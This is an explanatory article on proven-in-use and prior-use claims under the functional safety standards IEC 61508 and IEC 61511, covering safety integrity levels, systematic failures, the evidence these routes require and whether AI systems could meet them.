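# Proven-in-use claims in functional safety standards and whether AI systems could meet them

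## Safety integrity levels and the two kinds of failure

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that detect a dangerous situation and act to end it, such as railway signalling and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants. Its central standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment in most industries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998. IEC 61511 adapts it for the companies that design and run process plants. Under both standards, engineers justify their trust in a product mainly by showing how its makers specified, built and tested it. Both also allow engineers to argue that the product has already worked for a long time without failing dangerously. This argument is called "proven in use" in IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 has a close relative, "prior use".

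The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

### A high-pressure shutdown

In a chemical plant, fluid might flow into a pressure vessel at one end and out through a control valve at the other. About once a year, the control valve closes when it should not, and the pressure rises. If nothing stops the rise, the vessel may burst. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter for engineering students, describes a system that protects a vessel of this kind. A transmitter measures the pressure, a programmable controller compares the reading with a limit, and a shutdown valve on the inlet closes if the reading exceeds it.

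Closing the inlet when the pressure is too high is a safety function, an action a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state. A demand occurs each time the pressure passes the limit and the system has to act.

How reliable does the shutdown have to be? Suppose the plant's owner can tolerate an uncontrolled overpressure once in 1,000 years. Demands arrive once a year, so the protection as a whole must cut their frequency by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve supplies a factor of 10. That leaves a factor of 100 for the shutdown, which may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 100:

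1 demand per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 overpressure per 1,000 years

The multiplication holds only if the shutdown and the relief valve fail independently of each other.

The standards sort such targets into four grades, the safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 is the least strict and SIL 4 the most.

| SIL | On-demand operation: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Continuous or high-demand operation: dangerous failures per hour |
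|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ (one in 11 to 114 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ (one in 114 to 1,140 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ (one in 1,140 to 11,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ (one in 11,400 to 114,000 years) |

One failure in 100 demands is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Lundteigen takes the stricter grade, so the shutdown is a SIL 2 function. The grade applies to the whole function, from transmitter to valve, rather than to any single component. Some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they think nobody can realistically build and run a function that reliable, though many railway signalling functions are rated SIL 4.

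The table has two scales because some safety functions act only on demand, while others work all the time. A shutdown may sit idle for years, as the testing company Intertek (2026) points out, and its failure does harm only if a demand arrives while it is out of action. The first scale therefore measures the chance that a function will fail when a demand arrives. A controller that keeps a reaction from running away works continuously, and if it fails dangerously, the hazard follows with no further event. The second scale therefore measures dangerous failures per hour. The definitions that the IEC (1997) drafted for IEC 61508 set the boundary at roughly one demand a year, and functions that face more frequent demands go on the hourly scale.

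Both columns count only dangerous failures, which stop a safety function from working when it is needed or make it less likely to work. The inlet valve sticking open is a dangerous failure. If it closes unnecessarily, the plant loses a day's production but nobody is at risk. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, makes the same distinction with a car, where an engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance but a wheel that comes off at speed is a dangerous failure. A failure can be dangerous without causing an accident or even disabling the safety function. If one of the vessel's two transmitters fails, the other will still trip the valve, but the function is less likely to work when needed because it no longer has a backup.

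### Random hardware failures

Corrosion, heat and vibration cause random hardware failures, such as a valve sticking, a transmitter drifting or a circuit board burning out. Nobody can tell in advance when a particular valve will stick, but the failure rate across a large population of valves is steady. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) states in a note that equipment with many components fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times. An engineer can measure such a rate, or look it up in a handbook, and allow for it in the design.

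Some invented but reasonable figures show how the budget works. Let the dangerous failure rates in the shutdown be 0.3 per million hours for the transmitter, 0.1 for the controller and 1.5 for the valve, or 1.9 in all. Assume that these failures stay hidden until someone carries out a proof test, which here means operating the whole function once a year to see whether it still works. A part that fails at a random moment between two tests will lie dead for half a year on average before anyone notices. The chance that the function is dead when a demand arrives is then roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the test interval:

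0.0000019 per hour × 4,380 hours ≈ 0.0083

That is about one in 120, just inside the SIL 2 limit. If maintenance records show the valve sticking twice as often as expected, the figure rises to about 0.015, or one in 67, and the function no longer meets its target. The owner can fit a better valve, or halve the figure to about 0.0074 by testing every six months. IEC 61511 requires plant owners to repeat this calculation at intervals with the failure rates they have experienced, as Lundteigen explains. Counting failures in service is therefore routine for random hardware failures.

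### Systematic failures

Suppose instead that the spring in the valve's actuator is too weak to close the valve against the pressure of a real emergency. The valve closes in every proof test because the technicians test it at normal pressure. It will fail on every demand at high pressure, and so will every other valve of the same model in the same service. Lundteigen lists undersized actuators among the ways a reliable device can still be wrong for its job.

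This is a systematic failure, one caused by a fault in specification, design, software or procedure. It recurs whenever its trigger recurs. The main examples of triggers in the ILO Encyclopaedia are particular combinations of inputs, environmental conditions, bad sensor data and operator slips. Replacing the valve with another of the same model will not help, because the new one has the same spring. Adding an identical valve alongside the first will not help either, because the two will fail together. Only a change to the design, or to the procedure that allowed the fault, removes the cause.

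Software does not wear out, so engineers classify all its failures as systematic. If the controller's program mishandles an invalid pressure reading, it will do so every time that reading arrives, in every plant that runs the program.

The IEC note of 2003 rules out a rate for systematic failures on the ground that nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. The IEC draft of 1997 says only that nobody can quantify such failures accurately, which seems nearer the truth. If the trigger for a software fault occurs in one demand out of 500, the shutdown will fail on one demand out of 500 in that plant, and the vessel will burst just as it would with a stuck valve. But an engineer cannot work out this rate from the design, because anyone who knew about the trigger would have removed the fault. The rate also changes when the plant is run differently, because the trigger may then occur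 more often or not at all.

### What design evidence consists of

A safety integrity level (SIL) sets a numerical target for random hardware failures. The standards have no such number for systematic failures, so they prescribe methods of work instead, and the SIL determines how much care the developers must take. IEC 61508 separately grades the confidence that this care justifies. This grade is called systematic capability and runs from SC 1 to SC 4, in step with the SILs.

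Tables in the standard show which techniques are mandatory, highly recommended or recommended at each level. Documenting every step of development is mandatory at all levels, but the required thoroughness rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to high at SIL 4. Automatically checking the code for error-prone constructions has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

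All this work produces design evidence, starting with a specification. For the shutdown, Lundteigen's examples of suitable entries include a 500-millisecond time limit for the trip and a rule that an invalid pressure signal must put the system into a predefined safe state. Analysis covers the failure-rate sums above, checks of the code without running it, and sometimes mathematical proof that a design meets its requirements. Testing starts with single software modules, then moves to combined modules, the complete system, and finally the installed plant.

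Colleagues also review each other's work for mismatches between the specification and the program. An independent assessor later judges whether the team chose suitable methods and applied them properly. IEC 61511 requires one such assessment before a plant starts up. The assessor reads only a sample of the main documents.

Traceability links each requirement to the parts of the system that implement it. An assessor should be able to trace a requirement to trip on high pressure to pressure transmitter PT-101, the named channel and input card it is wired to, the logic that compares its reading with the limit, and the output channel that closes valve XV-101. The assessor can also trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves. In the third edition, the IEC (2026) gathers the traceability requirements for software into a single table and adds requirements for regression testing, which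 means repeating earlier tests after a change.

Specialists have complained for years about a weakness in this approach. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, objected that the software requirements mostly govern the development process, although nobody has reliably demonstrated that a given process causes a good product. Ladkin imagined a summer intern who uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a design fulfils its requirements. The team can then tick the box for formal methods, a highly recommended technique for the most critical software, whether or not the intern wrote down the right requirements. Design evidence is indirect because it shows that competent people took precautions against faults, and the reader has to infer that few faults remain.

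### Why engineers wanted an alternative

Design evidence is also often unavailable. The company that builds the shutdown system buys its transmitters from a manufacturer, which may regard the design files as trade secrets or may never have kept the required kind. According to Lundteigen, most industry-specific standards derived from IEC 61508 are written on the assumption that the products going into a system already have a certificate or documented evidence of proven use.

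Age makes the problem worse. Plants run for decades, and a transmitter model used on thousands of vessels since before 1998 was designed before its makers had IEC 61508 to follow. The engineers who designed it may have retired. In the 1980s, engineers were still arguing over whether to trust programmable controllers with safety functions, and Lundteigen recalls no widely accepted best practice for developing safety-critical software. Programs from those years stayed in service. Other software falls outside the standard because its developers wrote it for a general market, without a safety function in mind. An assessor who insisted on design evidence would have to reject all these products, including some with excellent reputations. The plant might then end up with a newly designed replacement that has immaculate paperwork but no operating record, and it is far from obvious that this would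 be safer.

There is money in it too. In Lundteigen's version of the shutdown, the usual rules on redundancy call for two pressure transmitters, while an alternative route for devices with an extensive failure history allows one. (That route deals with random hardware failures and is separate from a proven-in-use claim. It also requires more cautious failure rates, which may eat up the saving.)

An assessor ordinarily predicts how a product will behave from how it was made. The standards also allow a proven-in-use claim, in which the assessor bases the prediction on how the product has behaved, and the operating record substitutes for knowledge of how it was made. The record has to show that any systematic faults in the component are rare enough for the safety function it will serve. One advantage of this record over design evidence is that it concerns the product itself and not the diligence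 of its makers.

A service record covers only what has happened. A good analyst can work out from a drawing that the actuator spring is too weak for an emergency that has never occurred, but ten thousand successful closures at normal pressure would not reveal that weakness. The standards therefore accept a service record as evidence only if there has been enough use, the operating conditions match, the product is unchanged and the failure records are trustworthy.

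AI systems raise the question again because their design evidence is weak and their record of use is large. Lundteigen, who reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI, points out that training data replaces an explicit specification and that reviewers cannot check a trained system's code as they would a conventional program's. Yet people already use some AI systems millions of times a day, and it is tempting to use that history in place of the missing design evidence.

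## What IEC 61508 requires of a proven-in-use claim

IEC 61508 has seven parts, and four of them deal with operating history. Part 4 defines the terms. Part 2 sets requirements for the system and its hardware, and Part 3 does the same for software. Part 7 describes techniques and gives non-binding guidance.

Part 4 defines proven in use as a demonstration that dangerous systematic faults in an element, such as a transmitter, a valve or a piece of software, are unlikely enough for every safety function using it to reach its required SIL. The demonstration has to come from operating experience with one specific configuration of the element, so a transmitter's record with version 1 of its internal software does not automatically count for version 2. A record that is good enough for a SIL 1 function may fall short for a SIL 2 function.

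A proven-in-use claim needs more evidence than a good reputation. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls evaluating a company's proposal to put existing software into new American power reactors. The company argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. As stated, the argument omits most of what an assessor needs to know: which version ran, what inputs it received, how often it had to act, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

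### Three routes to systematic capability

The 2010 edition gives three ways to achieve systematic capability, each labelled S for "systematic". Route 1S requires the makers to develop the element according to the standard and produce the design evidence described above. Route 2S requires the claimant to show that the element is proven in use. Route 3S applies only to existing software whose makers did not follow the standard. The claimant makes up for the missing evidence by analysing and testing the software, and does not need a service record.

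The first edition already had a version of this last option. The IEC describes it in a question-and-answer text that the automation company Omron reproduces under a title beginning *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware*, and warns readers not to confuse it with proven in use. (E/E/PE stands for electrical, electronic or programmable electronic.)

Routes 1S and 3S both look unpromising for trained AI models because the design evidence for these models is weak. Anyone hoping to qualify one under IEC 61508 is therefore likely to consider Route 2S.

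### The conditions in clause 7.4.10

Suppose the owner of the pressure vessel wants to use a transmitter whose maker has no design files to show, but the same model has served on 600 other vessels for five years. The owner has to meet the conditions in clause 7.4.10 of Part 2. The text that Omron reproduces explains most of them, but it uses the first edition's numbering, where they are clauses 7.4.7.6 to 7.4.7.12.

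The element must first have a clearly restricted and specified functionality, because otherwise nobody could tell how much of its behaviour the record covers. The transmitter easily meets this requirement, since it only turns a pressure into a signal. An AI model that only reads a dial from a camera image might also meet it. A general-purpose language model would not, unless its owner confined it to one defined task and counted only its history on that task.

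The earlier conditions of use must also be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. The standard gives no number for "sufficiently close", but the comparison must cover anything that could trigger a systematic failure. For the transmitter, that includes the pressure range, the temperature, the fluid, the power supply, the settings and the equipment at the other end of the cable.

If the conditions differ in any way, the owner has to show by analysis and testing that unrevealed systematic faults are still unlikely enough for the required SIL. For example, if the 600 vessels held water at 20 bar and the new one will hold a solvent at 60 bar, an engineer has to work out which parts of the transmitter the higher pressure and the solvent could affect, and test those parts. This takes some knowledge of the design, even though the owner chose Route 2S because design evidence was lacking.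 A drawing and a materials list may be enough for a transmitter, but an engineer has no comparable way to work out which differences in the input matter for a neural network.

The claimed failure rate also needs a sufficient statistical basis. An engineer can use a record to put an upper limit on the rate, provided the future resembles the past. Annex D of Part 7, for example, calls for 3,000 demands without a failure to support SIL 2 at 95 per cent confidence. If each of the 600 vessels has had one demand a year for five years, the owner has exactly 3,000. The introduction to the IEC's draft of Part 2 for the third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), repeats the view described above that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". This is compatible with requiring a statistical basis if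 "in general" allows exceptions.

Those demands count only if somebody would have recorded a failure, so the standard requires adequate collection of failure data. The trade body for users of the standard spells out what this involves. In the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), which covers prior use as well, the minimum evidence includes:

- a formal system for gathering reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, with regular updates and reviews
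- a way of judging from those data whether the device suits its intended use
- recorded hours in use
- a record of revisions to the device's internal software
- evidence about the manufacturer's quality and configuration management
- evidence that the application is clearly comparable

The 61508 Association calls the requirements "very demanding" and cautions users to read the clauses closely before starting. The plant owner may pay a supplier to do the assessment but remains responsible for the result. A proven-in-use claim also still requires some evidence about the maker. Without some assurance about manufacturing and configuration control, the owner cannot know that the next transmitter off the line will be the same as the 600 in service.

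An assessor has to judge the evidence in light of the element's complexity, its contribution to risk reduction, the consequences if it fails and the novelty of its design. There is no formula for this. A simple valve of a familiar type presumably needs less evidence than a novel programmable controller, and by the same reasoning a large neural network would need a great deal.

Finally, the owner may use only the functions and interfaces that the evidence covers. Many transmitters can send a digital signal as well as an analogue one. If all 600 plants used the analogue output, the owner of the new vessel has no record for the digital output and must not rely on it. The 2010 edition also requires evidence that the functions the claim doesn't cover cannot interfere with the ones it does.

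An operating record can cover less than it seems to. IEC (2000), the first edition of Part 7, gives the example of a self-test routine that checks for hardware faults. If no hardware failed during the operating period, the routine had no faults to detect, so the record contains no evidence that it works. This is a serious difficulty for protective equipment in general, because normal service often exercises the most important function least.

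### What a service record cannot replace

A successful claim replaces the design requirements against systematic failures. Omron lists three other sets of requirements that still apply.

One set of requirements limits the SIL that a given hardware architecture can support. In the usual method, the limit depends on how many hardware faults the subsystem can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction, which is the share of hardware failures that either force a safe state or are detected by automatic diagnostics. A single transmitter with a microprocessor and a safe failure fraction of 80 per cent can support a function up to SIL 1, and a redundant pair can support SIL 2. Five years of excellent service on 600 vessels do not change this limit, so the owner still needs the second transmitter for SIL 2.

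The owner must also calculate the probability of dangerous random hardware failures for the whole function, whichever route was used to establish the transmitter's systematic capability. In the worked example above, this meant adding the transmitter's 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours to the rates for the controller and the valve. Field data may be the best source for the transmitter's rate.

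The third set concerns what the system does when it detects a fault. If the transmitter detects a broken sensor, the shutdown system might close the inlet valve at once, or it might run on the second transmitter for a limited time while a technician makes the repair. The designer has to choose the response in advance. A record without failures would not help here, because the system never had to respond to one.

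An AI model running on a computer would have to meet the same three requirements. Even a perfect record for the model would not establish whether one computer is enough, how often that computer breaks down or what happens when it does.

### Route 2S and Route 2H

The 2010 edition has another route with a very similar name, Route 2H (H for hardware), which also relies on field data. It is an alternative way to meet the architectural limits. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, an extract from an engineering handbook, the requirement on safe failure fraction lapses if the subsystem has a minimum amount of redundancy and users have supplied adequate failure-rate data. Route 2H allowed Lundteigen's shutdown to use only one pressure transmitter.

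The inlet valve with the weak spring shows why one route cannot replace the other. Suppose maintenance teams have looked after 2,000 of these valves for a decade and recorded every one that stuck, leaked or corroded. They have excellent data on random hardware failures, which Route 2H needs. But if they tested the valves only at normal pressure, they don't know whether the spring can close the valve at emergency pressure. An owner who used the data to justify a single valve would still have to address systematic faults by Route 1S or Route 2S, and an accurate Route 2S claim would fail because the earlier conditions did not include closure at emergency pressure.

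An assessor who reads "we have good field data" in a safety case has to ask which failures the data cover. Software has no random hardware failures, so field data about the software itself can only support Route 2S.

### Ten systems, 100,000 hours and one year

Under the heading "Field experience", Part 7 lists requirements that look like a threshold for a proven-in-use claim: an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least one year of service history. The 100,000 hours are probably a combined total, which ten systems running continuously would reach in about 14 months. If each system needed 100,000 hours, it would have to run for more than 11 years, and the one-year minimum would be redundant.

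These figures do not establish that an element is proven in use. Part 7 lists field experience as one of several measures for avoiding faults during system integration and validation. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip manufacturer's blog post, likewise distinguishes proven in use from the similar concepts of field experience, Route 2H and prior use.

| Provision | Failures it concerns | What a good record achieves |
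|---|---|---|
| Route 2S (proven in use) | Systematic | Replaces the design requirements against systematic failures |
| Route 2H | Random hardware | Lifts the requirement on safe failure fraction, given enough redundancy |
| Field experience in Part 7 | Systematic | Counts as one measure among several during integration and validation |

Under Annex D, a function that works continuously needs 3 million failure-free hours to support SIL 1 at 95 per cent confidence, and 30 million for SIL 2. The field-experience threshold of 100,000 hours is a thirtieth of the first figure and a three-hundredth of the second. A popular AI system could pass that threshold in an afternoon, but doing so would not prove much.

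Part 7 sets stricter conditions for software modules. The operating time or number of demands must match the SIL, there must have been no safety-related failures, and the experience must relate to a known demand profile. IEC's reason for the last condition is that more operating experience should lead to more knowledge of how the module behaves. If a program has handled the same three inputs ten million times, the last nine million repetitions have added very little to that knowledge.

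"No safety-related failures" is also hard to check because, according to a note in the same passage, a failure can be harmless in one setting and safety-critical in another. If the transmitter's software occasionally freezes for two seconds, an operator watching a display might not care, but the same freeze is dangerous in a shutdown that has to trip within 500 milliseconds. The owner of the new vessel therefore has to reclassify the failures in the old reports for the new use.

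The claimant must also document how the systems and applications in the record were selected. Otherwise a supplier could include only the sites where the system performed best. Even when a claim meets all these requirements, IEC expects a record to be enough on its own "only in rare cases".

That caution fits how assessors use operating history. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), a guide for software assessors, permits its templates at SIL 3 on certain conditions. One is that the developer adds arguments from confidence in use wherever possible, so the operating record supplements the design evidence rather than replacing it. The guide also reproduces an informal three-grade scale of rigour from Part 3. Field trials are an example of the lowest grade, which is the recommended minimum for SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 3 calls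 for the middle grade where it is available.

### The gap in the software rules

Part 3 of the 2010 edition lists the three routes for existing software in clause 7.4.2.12. For Route 2S, it refers the reader to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2. But Part 2 excludes software from its scope, so anyone with a software claim had to apply conditions that were not written for software.

Annex D of Part 7 was meant for existing software such as operating systems, compilers and library components, but it does not fill the gap. It requires the new system to use the identical software version, with a similar operational profile (the probability distribution of the software's inputs and operating conditions) and an effective system for reporting failures. Under the annex, software developed to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation in many applications. The annex is only a few pages long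 and carries a warning that only people competent in statistics should use it. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes its information as "sparse and sometimes misleading" and aims to replace it.

Ladkin was particularly worried about lax conditions. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) describes a hypothetical rugged temperature sensor that contains software. The sensor works in extreme environments, and its safety function requires it to keep working in even more extreme ones when something goes wrong with the surrounding system. Nearly all of its hours in service will come from its usual environment, but the safety function depends on how it performs in the more extreme one.

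In April 2013, the IEC group responsible for the software part asked its German members to draft better conditions. Ladkin announced the resulting draft of about three pages in July, in the message Loebl was replying to. Its central idea was that the relevant statistical properties of the future use must be identical to those of the recorded past use, and that the record must be true.

Ladkin had first tried a more ambitious approach, treating a program as a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of internal states whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. For such a machine, the same history of inputs always produces the same behaviour. The attempt failed partly because some programming languages are ambiguous and optimising compilers can introduce further variation, so the same source code need not always behave the same way. It also failed because there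 was no mature statistical method for telling from a program's behaviour whether it was a finite-state machine.

### IEC TS 61508-3-1

Three years later, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), generally known as IEC TS 61508-3-1, set new conditions for software. It is a technical specification, which the IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or when a full standard lacks enough support. The specification covers existing software only for functions of SIL 1 or SIL 2.

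IEC 61508 lets an element count as proven in use only if an available description of it covers the previous use and meets Part 3's rules for a software requirements specification. A claimant therefore needs a proper specification even on the route for products without design evidence. This makes sense, because nobody can count a program's failures without knowing what it should have done, but it is an obstacle for AI systems. An owner could write a specification after the fact for a narrow task, such as reading a dial to within one per cent, but it is hard to see how anyone could specify "give helpful answers to any question" precisely enough to settle whether a given answer was a failure.

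IEC also warns that software which meets the conditions on its history may still not be deterministic. Hidden internal states can change how a program runs even when the recorded circumstances are the same, and the specification restricts the reuse of software for this reason. For example, a hypothetical program that counts hundredths of a second might have a counter that overflows after 248 days. The failure would never occur at plants that restart their controllers every month, however many years of service they added up, but it would occur at the first plant that left its controller running for a year. An AI agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks and acts on them has far more internal state than a controller with a counter.

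According to another note, proving software in use could be difficult when its inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. Analogue values vary continuously and almost never repeat exactly, so a claimant can seldom show that the program has processed a particular combination of inputs before. Even a pressure transmitter has this problem, because its only important input is analogue. The problem is much larger for a model that takes photographs or free text as input.

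### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 changes the software rules more than the hardware ones. In Part 3, the IEC has incorporated the requirements of the 2016 specification into clause 7 and extended them to SC 3 and SC 4, the two highest grades of systematic capability. This closes the gap left by the reference to Part 2, and software could now in principle earn those two grades from its operating history.

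In practice, the highest SIL that a claim can support may not change much. Under the existing Annex D, a claim at 95 per cent confidence needs 30,000 failure-free demands for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4. For continuous operation, SIL 4 needs 3 billion failure-free hours. Few industrial products have such records, but widely used software might, which is one reason the change matters for AI. However, volume of use is the easiest condition for an AI system to meet.

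The IEC (2026) has also revised Annex D of Part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples. The changes to Part 2 that the IEC (2026) lists include nothing on proven in use, but they distinguish more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element has achieved. The 2025 draft keeps the conditions in clause 7.4.10, under the title Route 2S.

Voting on the new edition has closed, but the IEC had not published it as of early December 2026. Until it does, assessors have to judge proven-in-use claims against the 2010 edition and, for software, the 2016 specification.

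## Prior use in IEC 61511, and the rules for cars, railways, aircraft and nuclear plants

The owner of the pressure vessel runs a process plant, so IEC 61511 normally applies. Under Clause 11.5, the owner can justify putting a device in a safety system by showing that it complies with Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 or by arguing from prior use. Prior use is a documented assessment that the device is suitable, based on earlier operation in a similar environment. The first edition (IEC, 2003) allowed either route for SIL 1 to SIL 3 but required compliance with IEC 61508 for SIL 4.

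Neither way requires a certificate, although many engineers believe one is needed. A certificate is an outside body's confirmation that a manufacturer followed IEC 61508. Ed Marszal, who sits on the standard's committee and runs the consultancy Kenexis, thinks certificates are popular because buyers do not trust manufacturers' own claims of compliance.

### The plant operator makes the claim

In IEC 61511, the company that runs the plant makes the prior-use claim. The current edition (IEC, 2017) excludes manufacturers who want to claim that their devices are suitable for safety systems, and refers them to IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's guide for buyers, *The 61508 Purchasers Hymn sheet* (2017), accordingly rejects a salesperson's claim of "proven in use" or "prior use" as evidence for a SIL. It also cautions against reliability figures drawn from factory returns. A factory can count only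 the units that customers send back, so if a plant scraps a stuck valve and orders another, the manufacturer does not record the failure.

According to the 61508 Association, prior use looks attractive when an owner has to produce safety information for devices already in service, wants to replace old equipment, or cannot find a device assessed against IEC 61508. In each case the owner wants the device to qualify, so an assessor has reason to examine the records closely.

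In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal describes a case where a plant could not claim prior use for a device. The plant, in northern Ohio, made highly reactive chemicals and had a safety function that stopped a pump when the flow fell too low. If something blocked the outlet, the pump would heat the trapped liquid until it decomposed explosively. The plant wanted to replace its troublesome flow meter with a thermal dispersion switch, which infers flow from temperature differences. The switch's manufacturer had never heard of IEC 61508, and the plant had never used the switch.

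The manufacturer replied that other customers with similar processes were happy with the switch. Marszal rejected this because the manufacturer had an obvious incentive to say so. Experience with the same application at a sister plant would have been better evidence, as would experience at a neighbouring plant whose engineers could answer questions and show the switch at work. Failing that, Marszal suggested installing the switch as an indicator or backup alarm and recording its failures for a couple of years. Engineers could do the same with an AI system, logging its output while a conventional device provides the protection.

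### What the evidence must cover

Clause 11.5.3 calls for four kinds of evidence. One concerns the manufacturer's quality, management and configuration management systems, because new units have to match the old ones, as in a proven-in-use claim. Marszal learned this after replacing a suitcase that had survived years of constant travel. The new one was from the same brand, but the company had changed hands, and the suitcase broke on the second or third trip.

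The owner must also identify and specify the device adequately. Good experience with a manufacturer's float-type level gauge does not support a claim for its radar gauge. The current edition, unlike the first, ties the claim to a specific revision number. If the device changes, the owner has to evaluate the change and justify relying on the old evidence.

The device must also have performed well in a similar operating environment. A transmitter that works in clean natural gas may not survive dirty refinery gas. Marszal recalls a refinery that measured the level in a drum of acid gas with old-fashioned displacer gauges. They failed often, but the operators could recognise a failure from the trace on the screen and flush a gauge clean without stopping the plant. When the refinery installed a new safety system, it switched to a certified pressure-based gauge because it could find no certified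 displacer. Dirt caked over the new gauge's diaphragms and the readings stopped moving. Cleaning the diaphragms meant shutting down the whole refinery, so it reinstalled the displacers. The certificate was presumably accurate about the gauge's design, but it did not cover how acid gas would affect it.

Experience from ordinary process control also counts, which makes prior use much easier to show. IEC's reason is that a field device, such as a sensor or a valve, usually behaves the same way in safety and non-safety service. The 600 transmitters in the earlier example could therefore have spent their five years on control duty. Control experience transfers well for transmitters because they measure pressure all day in either role. It transfers less well for valves, because a control valve moves constantly, while a shutdown valve may stand still for a year and then have to close at once. Another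 note in the current edition, which Marszal reads out in the Kenexis podcast, uses this example to show how failure rates and failure modes can differ. An owner who relies on control-valve experience for a shutdown valve should therefore explain why the difference does not matter.

The last kind of evidence is the volume of experience. For field devices, IEC expects this evidence to come mainly from the owner's list of approved equipment. According to BIC Magazine's *Selecting instrumentation and controls for safety applications* (2017), equipment is added to such a list on the basis of demonstrated performance in service. The list can support a prior-use claim if the owner updates and monitors it regularly, adds devices only after enough experience, removes those that perform badly, and notes the process application where relevant. Such a list is practical, but it shows an assessor only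 that the plant still approves a transmitter, not how many the plant has, how long they have run or how many have failed.

It is also unclear how much the owner must write down. Clause 11.5.3.1 requires that evidence "shall be available", which Marszal takes to mean that the owner must be able to make the case on request, not that a finished document must already exist. Siemens (2022), an instrument maker, describes prior use as a documented assessment, in line with the definition above. The stricter reading is safer for the owner, because failures that nobody wrote down are hard to recover years later.

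### Tighter rules for programmable devices

The requirements grow with the freedom that a device gives its programmer. IEC 61511 sorts programmable devices by the language available to the user.

A modern pressure transmitter has a fixed program language, which means the plant can adjust its settings but cannot see or change its software. Prior use can justify such a device up to SIL 3. The owner must identify every setting that might affect safety and confirm that any default values are appropriate, which is tedious because some transmitters have hundreds of settings. At SIL 3, an assessment must also show from earlier use that the probability of hazardous failure from random or systematic causes is low enough, that the manufacturer applied appropriate hardware and software standards, and that the device has been used or tested in representative configurations. The first edition also required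 a safety manual.

Prior use can justify an ordinary programmable controller only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. Plant engineers program this kind of controller in a limited variability language, such as ladder logic, which has a restricted set of instructions. The owner must understand its dangerous failure modes, protect against them and prevent unauthorised changes. The controller's built-in software also needs a good history in safety applications, because experience in ordinary control is not enough.

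Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* describes the added protection. If the processor freezes, the controller's outputs stay as they were, and the shutdown valve remains open whatever the pressure. The owner therefore wires one output to a timer that cuts power to the valves when the output's regular pulses stop. Each input needs a second channel for comparison, and each output needs a return signal to confirm that it switched. A controller designed for safety has all this built in. Marszal would find it hard to recommend anything else for a new plant, because the extra engineering costs far more than a certified controller.

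SIL 2 requires a formal assessment with eleven further measures. They include checking that the program runs in the right order, testing with rapidly changing inputs, and deliberately inserting faults to see whether the controller detects them. Marszal thinks 99 per cent of control engineers could not do that last test, which requires knowledge of the controller's circuit boards. Marszal has been through the SIL 2 assessment for only two companies. One of them already had ordinary controllers on many offshore platforms, where replacing hardware can cost 10 to 100 times as much as on land. At this level, operating history is a minor part of the case, and most of the work is producing design evidence that the manufacturer never supplied.

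One of the eleven measures bans the system from using artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration. The ban dates from the first edition and remains in force. Marszal sees no present need for AI in plant shutdowns, because the dangerous conditions are well defined, but expects the committee to revisit the ban over the next decade or so and replace it with requirements.

The ban's wording covers only general-purpose controllers in SIL 2 functions. A camera might count as a field device with a fixed program if it reads a dial with a frozen model, meaning one whose weights, instructions, tools and surrounding software never change. The clause for those devices does not mention AI. The owner would still have to show enough good experience in similar conditions and, at SIL 3, name the appropriate software standards that the model's developers had applied.

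If a plant built its own AI system, its developers would almost certainly write the software in a general-purpose language such as Python or C++, which IEC 61511 calls a full variability language. The standard has no prior-use option for applications written in such languages and requires them to comply with IEC 61508.

### How prior use differs from proven in use

Prior use and proven in use are similar enough that engineers often use the terms interchangeably. *IEC 61511 Does NOT Require SIL-Certified Devices*, an article by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, distinguishes them by who collects and justifies the data. The manufacturer does this for a proven-in-use claim, and the end user does it for prior use. A manufacturer may have 50,000 transmitters in the field but know little about the fluids they are exposed to. A plant may have only 20, but its technicians know the fluid and the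 temperature, and they were there when one failed.

The two claims also differ in scope. A proven-in-use claim concerns the element itself, whereas a prior-use claim concerns a device installed in a particular kind of service. According to a note in the current edition, a prior-use claim covers the device, its communications, its utilities and its connections to the process, the part that failed in the refinery.

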